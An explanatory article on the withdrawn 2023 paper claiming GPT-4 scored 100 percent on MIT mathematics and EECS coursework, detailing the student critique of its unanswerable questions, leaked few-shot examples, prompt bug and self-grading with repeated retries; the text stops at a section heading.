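# "No, GPT4 can't ace MIT": the critique and withdrawal of the MIT curriculum paper

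## What the paper claimed and how it got a perfect score

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Florin and colleagues, is a withdrawn paper about how well AI systems can do university coursework. It appeared as a preprint, before peer review, on 15 June 2023. It reported that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released three months earlier, scored 100 percent on a test drawn from the courses that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) requires for its degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS).

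Iddo Drori, the last of the paper's 15 listed authors, announced it on Twitter on 16 June. His tweet drew more than 500 retweets in a day, according to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023). Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, saw it that Friday morning and decided within two hours that the dataset was suspect. Their critique, *What follows is a critical analysis*, circulated from 17 June under the title "No, GPT4 can't ace MIT". They had found unanswerable questions, prompts that contained the answers, and a program that retried questions until a grader marked the answers correct. Drori withdrew the paper on 24 June.

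The students criticised the evidence for the score and did not predict what AI would be able to do later. AI can now do much of undergraduates' work, according to a 2026 MIT report summarised in Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*.

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it writes out an answer. The text a user sends it is the prompt, and "prompt engineering" means searching for prompts that produce better answers. The paper's abstract reports the perfect score with prompt engineering, on a test set that excluded image-based questions. That test set had 288 questions. Some accounts of the paper left out these qualifications. The blog post *GPT-4 Is The Perfect Student* (2023) said that the team took 4,550 questions and that GPT-4 achieved a perfect score. A month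 later, iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), summarising an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, still described the original claim as 100 percent accuracy on the undergraduate curriculum.

### The dataset

Zhang and colleagues collected problem sets, midterm exams and final exams from 30 courses covering eight degree paths. Fifteen of the courses have mathematics course numbers and 15 have EECS ones. The collection holds about 1,680 questions, which divide into 4,550 parts. In the abstract, "questions" refers to these parts. Introduction to Machine Learning supplies 619 parts and Calculus I supplies 495, together almost a quarter of the total, while the Seminar in Algebra supplies 25.

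The group transcribed the material from PDF files into text and, by its own account, corrected the transcriptions by hand. It made each part a separate entry with an answer key (the solution recorded as correct) and labels for the question type (text or image) and solution type (a program, a multiple-choice letter, a number, an expression, an open answer or an image).

Parts of the same problem usually share a set-up, so each entry repeats the set-up and then adds its own question. In one problem from Introduction to Algorithms, a Professor Oak wants to sort his *n* "Critters". Every part opens with the same paragraph, which lists the sorting algorithms a student may choose from. In one part the professor then sorts the Critters by name, and in another by the number of battles they have fought. Repeating the set-up lets a model read each part on its own, but it also makes the parts nearly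 identical when a program compares their text. This mattered once the group began to pick worked examples automatically.

### From question to grade

For the main test, the group drew 288 of these parts at random, leaving out those with images. GPT-4 first answered each one from a zero-shot prompt, which contains the question but no solved examples.

GPT-4 then graded the answers as well. The grading step is a function of three things:

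G(Q, S, A) = g

Here Q is the question, S is the solution in the answer key, A is the model's answer, and g is a grade from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as solved. This automatic grading saves a great deal of labour on thousands of answers, many of them proofs or explanations, but it means that every score in the paper depends on how well GPT-4 grades answers as well as how well it solves problems.

Questions that fell short of a 5 went on to a few-shot prompt, which puts a few solved questions in front of the one the model has to answer. The group used three, and chose them by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. Treat each list as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, and the closeness of two texts becomes the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

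cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023) that the search ran over the dataset itself, and that the closest questions went into the prompt with their solutions. For the Critters question about battles, all three examples were other parts of the same problem. In the worst cases, the example repeated the test question word for word.

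The group next used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model is told to write out its reasoning before answering. They added this instruction to the few-shot prompt, so the model also received the three worked examples.

The questions still unsolved after that went to self-critique. The model was given its earlier answer and prompted to look for problems in it, then prompted again to improve the answer based on that critique.

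The last method used what the paper calls experts, on the idea that a model may answer better if the prompt first assigns it a suitable role. The program asks GPT-4 to name three experts who fit the course and the question, tells the model at the start of the prompt that it is one of them, and runs the earlier methods for each expert. Zhang and colleagues write that every question was solved once grading was complete across all the experts.

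This arrangement is a cascade, which applies each prompting method only to the questions that earlier methods left unsolved. Answers were graded by comparison with the answer key, and the grade decided whether a question got another attempt.

### What the 100 percent consists of

The paper gives the solve rate after each stage as a decimal. Multiplying by 288 gives approximate counts.

| Methods applied so far | Solve rate | Approximate questions solved | Added by this stage |
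|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.90 | 259 | – |
| + few-shot | 0.93 | 268 | 9 |
| + chain-of-thought | 0.95 | 274 | 6 |
| + self-critique | 0.97 | 279 | 5 |
| + experts | 1.00 | 288 | 9 |

The rows are running totals. The 93 percent in the second row is the share of questions that had earned a 5 from either of the first two methods, not the score for few-shot prompting alone. Solved questions were not attempted again, so the figure could not fall from one row to the next.

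Prompt engineering accounts for about 29 questions (28 to 30, given rounding), or a tenth of the test, so the leaked examples and repeated attempts can explain no more than that. Without those questions, GPT-4 would still have scored 90 percent by answering each question once with no prompt engineering. If that figure is also wrong, the problem must be in the questions or the grading.

The paper did not report a perfect score anywhere else. In a second test, on a set of 500 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions called ReClor, GPT-4 scored 0.87. Zhang and colleagues say they followed a similar process there, but the results table has no figures for the later stages.

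The paper's 100 percent is easy to confuse with its result for GPT-3.5, the older model, which solved about a third of the curriculum. *GPT-4 Is The Perfect Student*, citing the paper, reported that GPT-3.5's results ranged from 93 percent in introductory Python programming to 6 percent in Signal Processing.

The other is GPT-4's zero-shot solve rate of 0.88 on a much larger sample of 3,825 parts, which did include images. An appendix presents this as the solve rate on the entire dataset, although the sample leaves out 725 parts. It has no parts from three courses (electromagnetics, computational cognitive science and topology) and only one of the 224 parts from a fourth, Signals, Systems and Inference. For Signal Processing, GPT-3.5's weakest course, the rate is 0.74. By the paper's own grading, GPT-4 missed about one part in eight on a single attempt, which was a strong result for 2023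 but well short of a perfect score.

In that larger run, GPT-4 also scored suspiciously well on parts that involved images. Its solve rate was 0.79 on the 879 parts with an image in the question. On the 147 parts where the correct answer is an image, it was 0.89, compared with 0.06 for GPT-3.5. But OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement of the model, described image input as a research preview that was not publicly available, and said outside programmers could send only text. The model's output was also limited to text. The code that the group released, parts of which 新智元 reprinted, sends GPT-4 only the text of the question.

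Some of this has innocent explanations. A question that comes with a picture may still be answerable from its text, and a model can describe a sketch or write code that draws one. The released program handles the 288-question test, so the larger run may have used a different one. But a model that cannot see diagrams should fail many of the questions about them. Nearly four in five were marked as solved, so the marking is the first thing to suspect.

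The scores by type of solution are odd in the same direction. Multiple choice scores lowest, at 0.81, and open answers score among the highest, at 0.91, although one would expect picking from a list to be easier than writing out an argument. Part of the gap may come from which courses use which format, but multiple choice also leaves a grader the least room to be lenient.

### What the group released

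The paper's appendix links to a public code repository and offers the source code and fine-tuned models, which are existing models that the group had trained further on the MIT material. Good First Issue's *kpe/MITQ*, a listing of a copy of that repository, describes its purpose as "reproducing GPT results". The full collection of 4,550 parts stayed private. According to the comment on Drori's withdrawal notice, the group had not received permission to release the data or the model fine-tuned on it.

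The test set, however, was available. The program reads its questions from a file named MIT_test_set.csv, in which each row holds a question, its recorded solution and the three worked examples that go with it. Chowdhuri and colleagues could therefore go through the questions one at a time, see what else GPT-4 was given when it answered, and follow in the code what happened after each grade, all without asking the authors for anything. The authors deserve some credit for that openness, which is a large part of why a detailed rebuttal appeared only two days after the claim.

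### An older claim

Drori, then an associate professor of the practice at Boston University with a visiting post at MIT, was making a version of the claim before GPT-4 came out. In slides dated 27 January 2023, titled *AI Generated Classes*, Drori (2023) reported that ChatGPT unaided could handle "only" a third of the MIT curriculum. According to the same slide, the group's latest method "automatically graduates from MIT in Mathematics and EECS", in every major and with a grade of A. The method's techniques included self-correction and program synthesis, in which the model writes a short program that computes the answer.

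In a version of the talk from 17 February, also titled *AI Generated Classes*, Drori repeats the one-third figure for a model used "as is". He lists four learning approaches as ways for language models to pass the MIT curriculum: few-shot learning, chain of thought, program synthesis and self-error correction. Three of them are stages of the June cascade. To justify them, he compares giving a model a bare question to asking a sophomore on the first day of orientation to solve the whole curriculum with no study and no scratch paper. This is a reasonable defence of worked examples in general, since students do study solved problems before an exam, but it holds only if those problems are different from the ones on the exam.

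The February slides also list images as a challenging question type and proofs as a challenging concept. Four months later, the paper reported 0.79 on image questions. Both versions of the talk list a manuscript on the subject as under review. In January, more than six weeks before the public release of GPT-4, the manuscript was titled "Automatically graduating from MIT Mathematics and EECS at a human level".

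## Unsolvable questions, duplicates and leaked answers

Chowdhuri and the two other critics were EECS students due to graduate in 2024, so they knew the curriculum firsthand. Within an hour of finding the paper they doubted its method, and within two they doubted its data. They went through the test set entry by entry, marked the entries that could not be right, and wrote short scripts for checks too tedious to do by eye. They later posted their replication code and a grading spreadsheet that anyone could comment on. They held the supervisors responsible and asked readers not to blame the paper's undergraduate authors.

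### Questions nobody could answer

At least 10 of the 288 questions lack the information needed to answer them, according to the account of the critique in 新智元. One asks the student to compare the weights of two disks and explain the answer, but the text describes it as a "variation on problem 2", and problem 2 is missing. Another asks what is wrong with the output after the student types in a given prompt. Answering it would require an interactive terminal, which GPT-4 did not have, and an IP address known only at MIT. If GPT-4 had known the address, that would have shown that information had leaked. Two more, about a propagation delay and about calls that run in parallel, omit conditions needed to solve them. Another entry is a statement rather than a question.

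The way Zhang and colleagues built the dataset probably explains some of this. They repeated a problem's set-up in each of its parts, but that does not help when the problem refers back to a different one. Propagation delay is the time a signal takes to pass through a circuit, and students usually work it out from a circuit diagram. Someone may have labelled this question as text, in which case GPT-4 would have received it without the diagram. Even so, anyone reading these entries would have noticed that something was missing, which is awkward for a group that reported "manually correcting each question and answer".

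These questions put a ceiling on an honest score. A solver that gets every answerable question right, and none of the others, scores

(288 − 10) / 288 = 278 / 288 ≈ 0.965

新智元 puts the share of bad questions at about 4 percent, which is closer to 11 or 12 questions than to 10. With 12, the highest possible score drops to 95.8 percent. Either way, 100 percent is too high, and the students could see that before reading any of GPT-4's answers.

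Wccftech suggests that either the prompts contained solutions or the grading was wrong. GPT-4 may also have seen the course material during training, or it may have guessed, since a question with missing information can still have a yes-or-no answer. Or the answer key may have been so vague that any sensible reply matched it. None of these explanations would show that GPT-4 could solve the problem. 新智元 also quotes hardmaru, a former Google Brain researcher, who was dismayed that machine learning experts had promoted a 100 percent result without suspicion.

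The ceiling rules out only the scores at the end of the cascade. The solve rate after self-critique, 0.97, corresponds to 278 to 280 questions, which is at the ceiling or just above it, and the final score is at least 10 questions too high. The zero-shot rate of 0.90 is well below the ceiling, so the unsolvable questions do not refute it. They would count against it if GPT-4 had received full marks on some of them at that stage, but the paper does not report results for individual questions.

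OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to one of its own models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks taken from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description never explicitly asked for. OpenAI took these successes as a sign of contamination, meaning the model had seen the test material in training.

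Ten bad questions in 288 is not an unusual rate. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 6.49 percent of its questions are faulty, based on 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, that 14 experts re-annotated. In virology, 57 percent of the questions they checked had errors. Some of the faults are much like the missing problem 2. For example, an econometrics question refers back to an "equation 16" that isn't there.

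The two rates are not directly comparable. The MMLU estimate also includes wrong answer keys and badly worded options, while the students counted only questions that nobody could answer as written. If the MIT answer key also had mistakes, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be lower still.

Gema and colleagues also compared models' scores on sound and faulty questions in the seven subjects with the most errors. The models generally did worse on the faulty questions, as expected, since a model that knows the subject will disagree with a wrong answer key. In professional law and formal logic, however, some scores on the faulty questions were as good or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised those questions along with their wrong answers. In the MIT test, GPT-4 got full marks on all the unanswerable questions.

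A near-perfect score can still be genuine if the testers recheck the answers they marked wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through the company's coding tool Codex, got 49 right. The group had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, their solutions matched Astra's answers.

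Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key can raise a score but never lower it. The risk is small here because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so a model was unlikely to match a wrong answer in the key by accident. After the runs, Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and they changed the grading key to accept the agents' choices. Astra's one failure was on a problem with slightly imprecise data and some play on the wording, which no other agent solved either. A model should fail a shaky question, or at least the marking should be disputed, but in the MIT test the answers to all the shaky questions were marked correct.

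### Duplicates

The students found that 14 of the 288 questions were duplicates, either identical or different by only a few characters. Duplicates alone have little effect on a score. They give some questions double weight and make the test slightly smaller than it looks (281 different questions, if the 14 form seven pairs).

They do suggest that the full dataset contained many more copies. In the paper's larger GPT-4 run there were 2,946 parts without images. If the 288 test questions came at random from roughly that pool, the chance of drawing both members of a given pair was

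(288 / 2,946) × (287 / 2,945) ≈ 0.0095

or about one in a hundred. Seven pairs in the sample would therefore imply about 700 pairs in the pool. That would put half the pool in pairs, which is hard to believe. A smaller number of questions may have appeared many times each, or the draw may have been less random than the paper describes. But seven pairs are very unlikely to turn up by chance if the dataset had only a handful of duplicates.

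Copies could do more harm at the few-shot stage, where one copy of a question could turn up as a worked example for another.

### Examples that gave away the answer

The students accepted few-shot prompting as fair when the examples differ enough from the test question. The embedding search that chose the examples caused the trouble because it favours other parts of the same problem, which share most of their text with the test question. An exact copy is the closest possible match, so the search will pick it whenever the dataset contains one.

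Close matches did suit another aim of Zhang and colleagues, which was to work out which courses are prerequisites for others by checking which questions help a model to answer which. For a test of ability, however, the program should have left out duplicates and other parts of the same problem, or taken its examples from a separate pool. The group knew about this kind of risk, since they split the data into training and test sets "to ensure a fair evaluation" when they fine-tuned an open model. Yet some of the examples GPT-4 received were word-for-word copies of the test questions. Chowdhuri and colleagues compared this to a student being "fed the answers to a test" just before taking it.

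To see how widespread the problem was, the students wrote a script that measures how much of a test question reappears in its examples. For a test question *q* and an example *e*, it finds the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both texts, and divides the length of that run by the length of the shorter text:

overlap(q, e) = length of longest common run / min(length of q, length of e)

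Each test question has three examples, and the script keeps the highest of the three values. Suppose the test question is "Let n = 12. Is n even?", which has 22 characters with spaces, and the three examples are these:

| Example in the prompt | Longest common run | Length of shorter text | Overlap | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let n = 12. Is n even? | 22 | 22 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Let n = 12. Is n prime? | 17 | 22 | 0.77 | No |
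| Let n =12. Is n even? | 14 | 21 | 0.67 | Yes |

The script would correctly record 1.00 for this question, because the first example is a copy and its solution is the answer. The other two rows show how the measure can mislead. The third example is also a copy, but a missing space splits the common run in two and lowers the overlap to 0.67. The second example scores higher, at 0.77, even though it is a different question with a different answer.

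The second kind of error matters more for the MIT data, since parts of one problem repeat the same set-up. The parts of the problem about Professor Oak and his Critters, for example, would all have high overlaps. An example that gives the algorithm for sorting the Critters by name may help by showing what kind of answer the key contains, but it does not reveal which algorithm to use for sorting them by battles fought. Even an overlap of 1 is not conclusive, because the script divides by the length of the shorter text, so a short example that appears whole inside a longer question also gets a 1.

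The students plotted the overlaps as a histogram, which showed that many examples were very similar to their test questions. The histogram cannot show how many answers leaked, because counting them would require comparing each example's solution with the answer key. Chowdhuri and colleagues wrote that "a significant portion" of the test data was contaminated, and some of it certainly was, given the verbatim copies.

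The examples in the prompt could have affected the score on the 29 or so questions that GPT-4 had not solved zero-shot. About 15 of these got full marks at the few-shot and chain-of-thought stages, where the prompt included the examples. The examples could have influenced the answers to the other 14 too, because in the released program the self-critique step starts from the answer that GPT-4 has just written with the examples in its prompt, and the prompt for each new expert includes the same three examples.

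### A prompt with its parts swapped

The zero-shot prompt had no examples that could leak answers, but the released code assembles it incorrectly. The function that builds the prompt expects the role GPT-4 should play, followed by the question, but the program supplies them in the opposite order. Python raises no error because both are text.

If the expert for the toy question is Leonhard Euler, then according to the paper the prompt should tell GPT-4 that it is Euler and ask it to solve the question. The released code would instead tell GPT-4, "You are Let n = 12. Is n even?", and then ask it to answer the question "Leonhard Euler". This looks like a simple mistake, since the calls for the few-shot prompts, on the next lines, put the expert first and the question second.

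新智元 concludes that every zero-shot result came from a faulty prompt. Wccftech describes the responses as too confused to grade. That probably overstates the damage, because the prompt still contains the full question, though misplaced. A capable model might work out what the user wanted and answer it, or it might write about Euler instead. The students reran the zero-shot test and released the output, but had not had time to check it when they posted their update.

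It is also unclear whether this code produced the published figures. The program reads the 288-question test file and saves every answer with its grade, so the group could have built their results table from its output. But the table starts with plain GPT-4 and adds experts only at the end, while the released program puts an expert into every zero-shot prompt. The group may have used a different script for the first stage.

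The swapped arguments would have made the test harder for GPT-4, so they cannot explain its high score. If the 0.90 did come from this code, GPT-4 got full marks on nine questions in ten even though it received an expert's name in place of the question. GPT-4 may have been very good at inferring the intended prompt, but it is at least as likely that the grading was too lenient.

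## GPT-4 as grader, with retries until an answer passed

GPT-4 graded its own answers, and those grades determined whether it got another try. Self-grading and grade-dependent retries would each have made the score less reliable. Combining them was worse, because every retry gave a lenient grader another chance to pass a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4 had the answer key and graded each course in the role of the same "generic expert", such as an MIT professor teaching Calculus I. This is fairly reasonable, since comparing an answer with a key is usually easier than solving the problem. It works best when the answer is a number or a letter. When the answer is a proof, the grader has to decide whether an argument that differs from the key is also valid, which takes much the same understanding as writing one. 新智元 relays the concern that GPT-4 has hidden misunderstandings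 in technical subjects, so it may mark its own wrong answers as correct.

A human check could have caught this. Wccftech reports a claim that people double-checked GPT-4's responses by hand, but the paper's section on grading describes no such check.

### Up to 15 attempts per question

For each of the three experts, the released program tries the zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts in turn, and a separate call to GPT-4 grades each answer. If all three prompts fail, the program runs up to two critiques, each producing a new answer that is also graded. That allows up to five graded attempts per expert, or 15 in total.

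A passing answer ends the current expert's round, but the program still goes on to the next expert. Each question therefore gets at least three graded attempts, and the whole test takes between 864 and 4,320. One passing attempt seems to have been enough to count a question as solved. Elsewhere the paper says that the experts' answers feed into a collective decision, but the loop has no step that combines the answers or puts them to a vote.

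The second critique begins, "Please provide feedback on the following incorrect answer." The word "incorrect" is there only because a grader with the answer key had just rejected the answer, not because GPT-4 had worked out on its own that it was wrong. Researchers call it oracle feedback when a program uses the correct answer to decide whether the model should try again. On a yes-or-no question, the word "incorrect" reveals the answer. 新智元 compares this to someone with an answer sheet telling a student "right" or "wrong" until the student gets it right.

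The paper's own mathematics describes a fairer test than the one the program ran. Zhang and colleagues state their aim as finding

max_W E[g(f(W, Q), S)]

where W is the text placed around the question Q, f is the model, S is the solution in the key, g is the grade, and E is the average over all questions. This asks for the single W that works best across the whole dataset. The cascade instead keeps the best grade for each question separately:

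E[max_W g(f(W, Q), S)]

The cascade can never score lower than the best single prompt, and it usually scores higher. Suppose half of a test is algebra and half is calculus, and one prompt solves only the algebra and another only the calculus. The best single prompt scores 50 percent, while the cascade scores 100. Someone with a new problem could not count on that score, because they would already need to know the answer to tell which prompt had worked.

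### What retries do to a score

If every attempt has the same chance *a* of being accepted, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is accepted is

1 − (1 − a)^n

| Chance that one attempt is accepted | After 5 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 25% | 76% | 99% |

The last row shows the expected results of random guessing among four options. Multiple-choice questions made up 16 percent of the test set, according to 新智元, or about 46 questions. If each had four options, a program guessing at random would get 11 or 12 right on the first try, on average. With 15 guesses per question, it would miss fewer than one on average.

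Independence is a strong assumption because a model that misreads a question will tend to misread it again, so later attempts usually add less than the formula predicts. The second critique has the opposite effect, at least on multiple-choice questions, because it shows GPT-4 an answer to rule out.

By the paper's solve rates, the few-shot stage solved about 9 of the 29 questions that zero-shot left unsolved, chain-of-thought solved 6 of the remaining 20, and self-critique solved 5 of the remaining 14. The share solved stayed at around a third, though one would expect it to fall as the easier questions dropped out. The expert stage then solved all nine that were left. If each attempt at those nine had a 20 to 30 percent chance of acceptance, and the expert stage allowed ten more attempts at each, the chance that all nine would pass is between 36 and 77 percent. The numbers are small and the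 calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but the final step from 97 to 100 percent is about what one would expect from retrying alone.

The formula counts accepted answers, and some of those are wrong. Let *c* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

a = cs + (1 − c)f

For a question that nobody could answer, *c* is close to zero, so *a* is close to *f*. A grader that accepts one wrong answer in 20 would still accept an answer to more than half of such questions within 15 attempts.

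More attempts do not make the accepted answers more trustworthy. If a hard question has *c* = 0.10, and the grader accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09), or 53 percent, of the accepted answers are correct, whether the limit is two attempts or two thousand. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue more generally, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, that if a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, resampling until one passes cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit, however much computing is used. On programming tasks, once they counted the harm from wrong answers that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

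With a perfect grader, the MIT figure would have been a legitimate measure of "coverage", which *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) defines as the share of problems that at least one of many attempts solves. Coverage matters when a quick and reliable check exists, because a user can then generate many answers and keep one that passes. Without such a check, the user has to choose another way, such as taking the most common answer or the one that a scoring model rates highest. Both methods did poorly in that study compared with a perfect checker.

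### A warning from 2022

Drori had already faced this objection. In August 2022, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published *A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They reported that OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained further on code, could solve 81 percent of a sample of university mathematics questions by writing programs. Codex solved 71 percent with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and another 10 percent when examples were added (few-shot).

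Two weeks later, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) how the program detected that zero-shot had failed and it should switch. He considered the innocent possibility that it switched whenever Codex wrote code that would not run. But then some of the code should have run and given a wrong answer, and the paper he was criticizing mentioned no such cases. He thought it much more likely that the program was "using the recorded correct answer to guide its actions". If so, he wrote, readers should throw out the few-shot results or treat them with great caution.

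The PNAS paper supports his objection. In its few-shot step, if the generated code "does not output the correct answer", the group adds another solved example, up to five in all. Checking this requires the answer key. The objection affects only the ten percentage points above the 71 percent, which come to 17 or 18 of the 175 course questions.

Davis also found lenient marking. One question asked the system to describe the graph of a function, and it got credit for drawing the graph. Another asked whether a series converges. The code computed a limit, then printed "The series converges" without using the result. The answer happened to be right, but there were only two possible answers.

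Even so, Davis called the program "very impressive" and a major advance on earlier systems. In a footnote he said he meant "cheating" in a technical sense and was accusing the group of sloppiness, not deliberate wrongdoing. Drori's group does not appear to have published a reply. Ten months later the curriculum paper openly described the same practice, with a cascade that ran "until achieving a perfect score".

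The practice was fairly common at the time. 新智元 notes that many papers about GPT models used cascades of prompts, and quotes hardmaru's complaint that authors who keep trying prompts on a test with known answers are indirectly telling the model what to write.

### Self-correction without the answer key

A few months after the MIT paper, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much difference an answer key makes. They asked GPT-4 a question, then told it to review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as one was correct. In the other, GPT-4 had to decide whether to change its answer. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require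 combining several facts).

| GPT-4's accuracy (%) | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| Up to two corrections, with the key | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| One correction, without the key | 91.5 | 79.5 | 49.0 |
| Two corrections, without the key | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key, the score cannot fall, because the program never lets the model change a correct answer. Without it, GPT-4 changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. The samples were small, with 200 questions for each of the first two tests and 100 for HotpotQA, so the gain on GSM8K is four questions and the loss after two rounds is 13.

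Huang and colleagues also warn that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look useful. They tested this on a writing task where the model had to include a list of given concepts in its text. When they reproduced an earlier method, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they wrote clearer instructions for the first attempt, it scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A similar problem may affect the MIT results, because only the program's zero-shot prompt had its parts swapped. If the published scores came from that code, part of the gain from few-shot prompting may come from having the parts of the prompt in the right places.

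Later work is less negative about self-correction, though it finds some of the same problems. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested several methods on common sense, mathematics and programming, and found that self-correction can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Models already trained to reason at length gained little from it and took much longer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues gave six models up to five rounds of revision without an answer key. On open-ended questions, accuracy rose in the first round or two, then levelled off or fell as the models began to replace correct answers with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, they rarely changed a wrong first choice. A model that sticks to its first choice gains less from retries than a random guesser would, so the 99 percent in the table above is probably too high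 for GPT-4.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much an answer key adds to retries. A detector flagged 540 of a model's answers as suspect, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were correct, and the model tried each of them again. The retries fixed 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the correct ones wrong, for a net gain of eight. If the program had used the key to retry only the flagged answers that were wrong, the gain would have been 58.

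### How far to trust a model's grades

Evidence on model graders is mixed, but they tend to be generous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers for AI training, cites a test on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems in which a language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. Some graders even accept an answer consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Such answers got past Llama-3-70B 80.6 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, 14.6 percent. Other graders are too strict. One specialised model accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

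None of these rates necessarily applies to GPT-4 grading MIT coursework with the solutions provided, but they show that an error rate of several percent is ordinary. At that rate, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer can reach about half over 15 attempts.

Partial marks add another source of error. RAND, a research organisation, reported in 2026 that its automatic graders were off by 9 to 25 percentage points on average when marking open-ended answers. On the MIT paper's scale of 0 to 5, that would be about 0.5 to 1.25 marks. An error of one mark could cause a nearly correct answer to be counted as solved. RAND's best grader did about as well as a small group of human non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

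GPT-4 may also have favoured answers written in its own style, a bias known as self-preference. The grading would have been risky even without this bias. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. The answer key helps only as far as the grader understands it. If GPT-4 gets a proof wrong because it misunderstands a theorem, it may well overlook the same mistake when it compares that proof with a correct one.

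### The students' regrading

Chowdhuri and colleagues reran the zero-shot test and graded the answers by hand, with help from PhD-level experts who had contacted them after the critique came out. By their last update they had covered 96 questions, a third of the test. About 58 percent of the answers were correct, compared with the 90 percent reported in the MIT paper. Another 32 percent were incorrect, and the remaining tenth were mostly correct or came from invalid questions.

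If the 96 questions were a random sample, the margin of error on the 58 percent would be about 10 points either way. Counting all of the remaining tenth as correct raises the figure to 68 percent, with a range of roughly 59 to 77, which is still well below 90. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

But the result is provisional. The students warned that they had not double-checked the grades and could not vouch for each one until they finished. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives their result as 62.5 percent, perhaps from an earlier stage or counting some of the partly correct answers. The critique still describes the grading as under way, and the students do not seem to have published a final figure.

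There is also reason to doubt that lenient grading explains the whole gap. If 58 percent of the original answers were correct and GPT-4 accepted all of those, it would have had to accept about 76 percent of the wrong ones as well to reach 90:

0.58 + 0.42 × 0.76 ≈ 0.90

That is more than twice the rate in the MATH-500 test. GPT-4 may have graded long, plausible answers that leniently. But the students graded new answers, which may have been worse than the originals, and the human markers may have been stricter than the paper's rules required.

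The regrading suggests that GPT-4's marking affected the score more than the retries did. The retries and leaked examples together affected at most about 29 questions, while a drop from 90 to 58 percent across the full test would mean about 92 fewer correct answers.

The students recommended that researchers who use GPT-4 as a grader at least compare its marks with human ones on a random sample of the data. They did not object to automatic grading as such. Checking only the doubtful cases is less reliable. The American Physical Society described a 2025 study in which a model graded physics students' answers five times each, and instructors rechecked the 10 to 15 percent on which the five grades varied most. Most of the model's grades were accurate, but the recheck caught only about 40 percent of those that might be wrong. The rest were among the grades the model gave consistently, and a random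 sample would include some of these.

If a third of the answers that GPT-4 accepted were wrong, as the regrading suggests, someone who checked just ten of them at random would have had a 98 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.

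## The withdrawal, the professors' statement and later tests on university courses

Drori posted the paper on Thursday, 15 June 2023. It spread widely on Twitter on Friday, and Chowdhuri announced the critique there on Saturday. Drori withdrew the paper on 24 June, nine days after posting it, and three of his co-authors disowned it in a public statement the same day. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported the story on 7 July.

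By 19 June the critique had drawn reactions from prominent people in AI, which 新智元 collected. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, called the paper really bad and another example of misplaced faith in GPT-4. It reminded him of equally exaggerated claims about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people are thinking. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reposted a comment that called the paper seriously flawed. The commenter said the episode was a reminder that preprints aren't peer-reviewed and showed the value of review by public volunteers. According to iSchools, the warm response surprised the students who wrote the critique.

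### What the professors alleged

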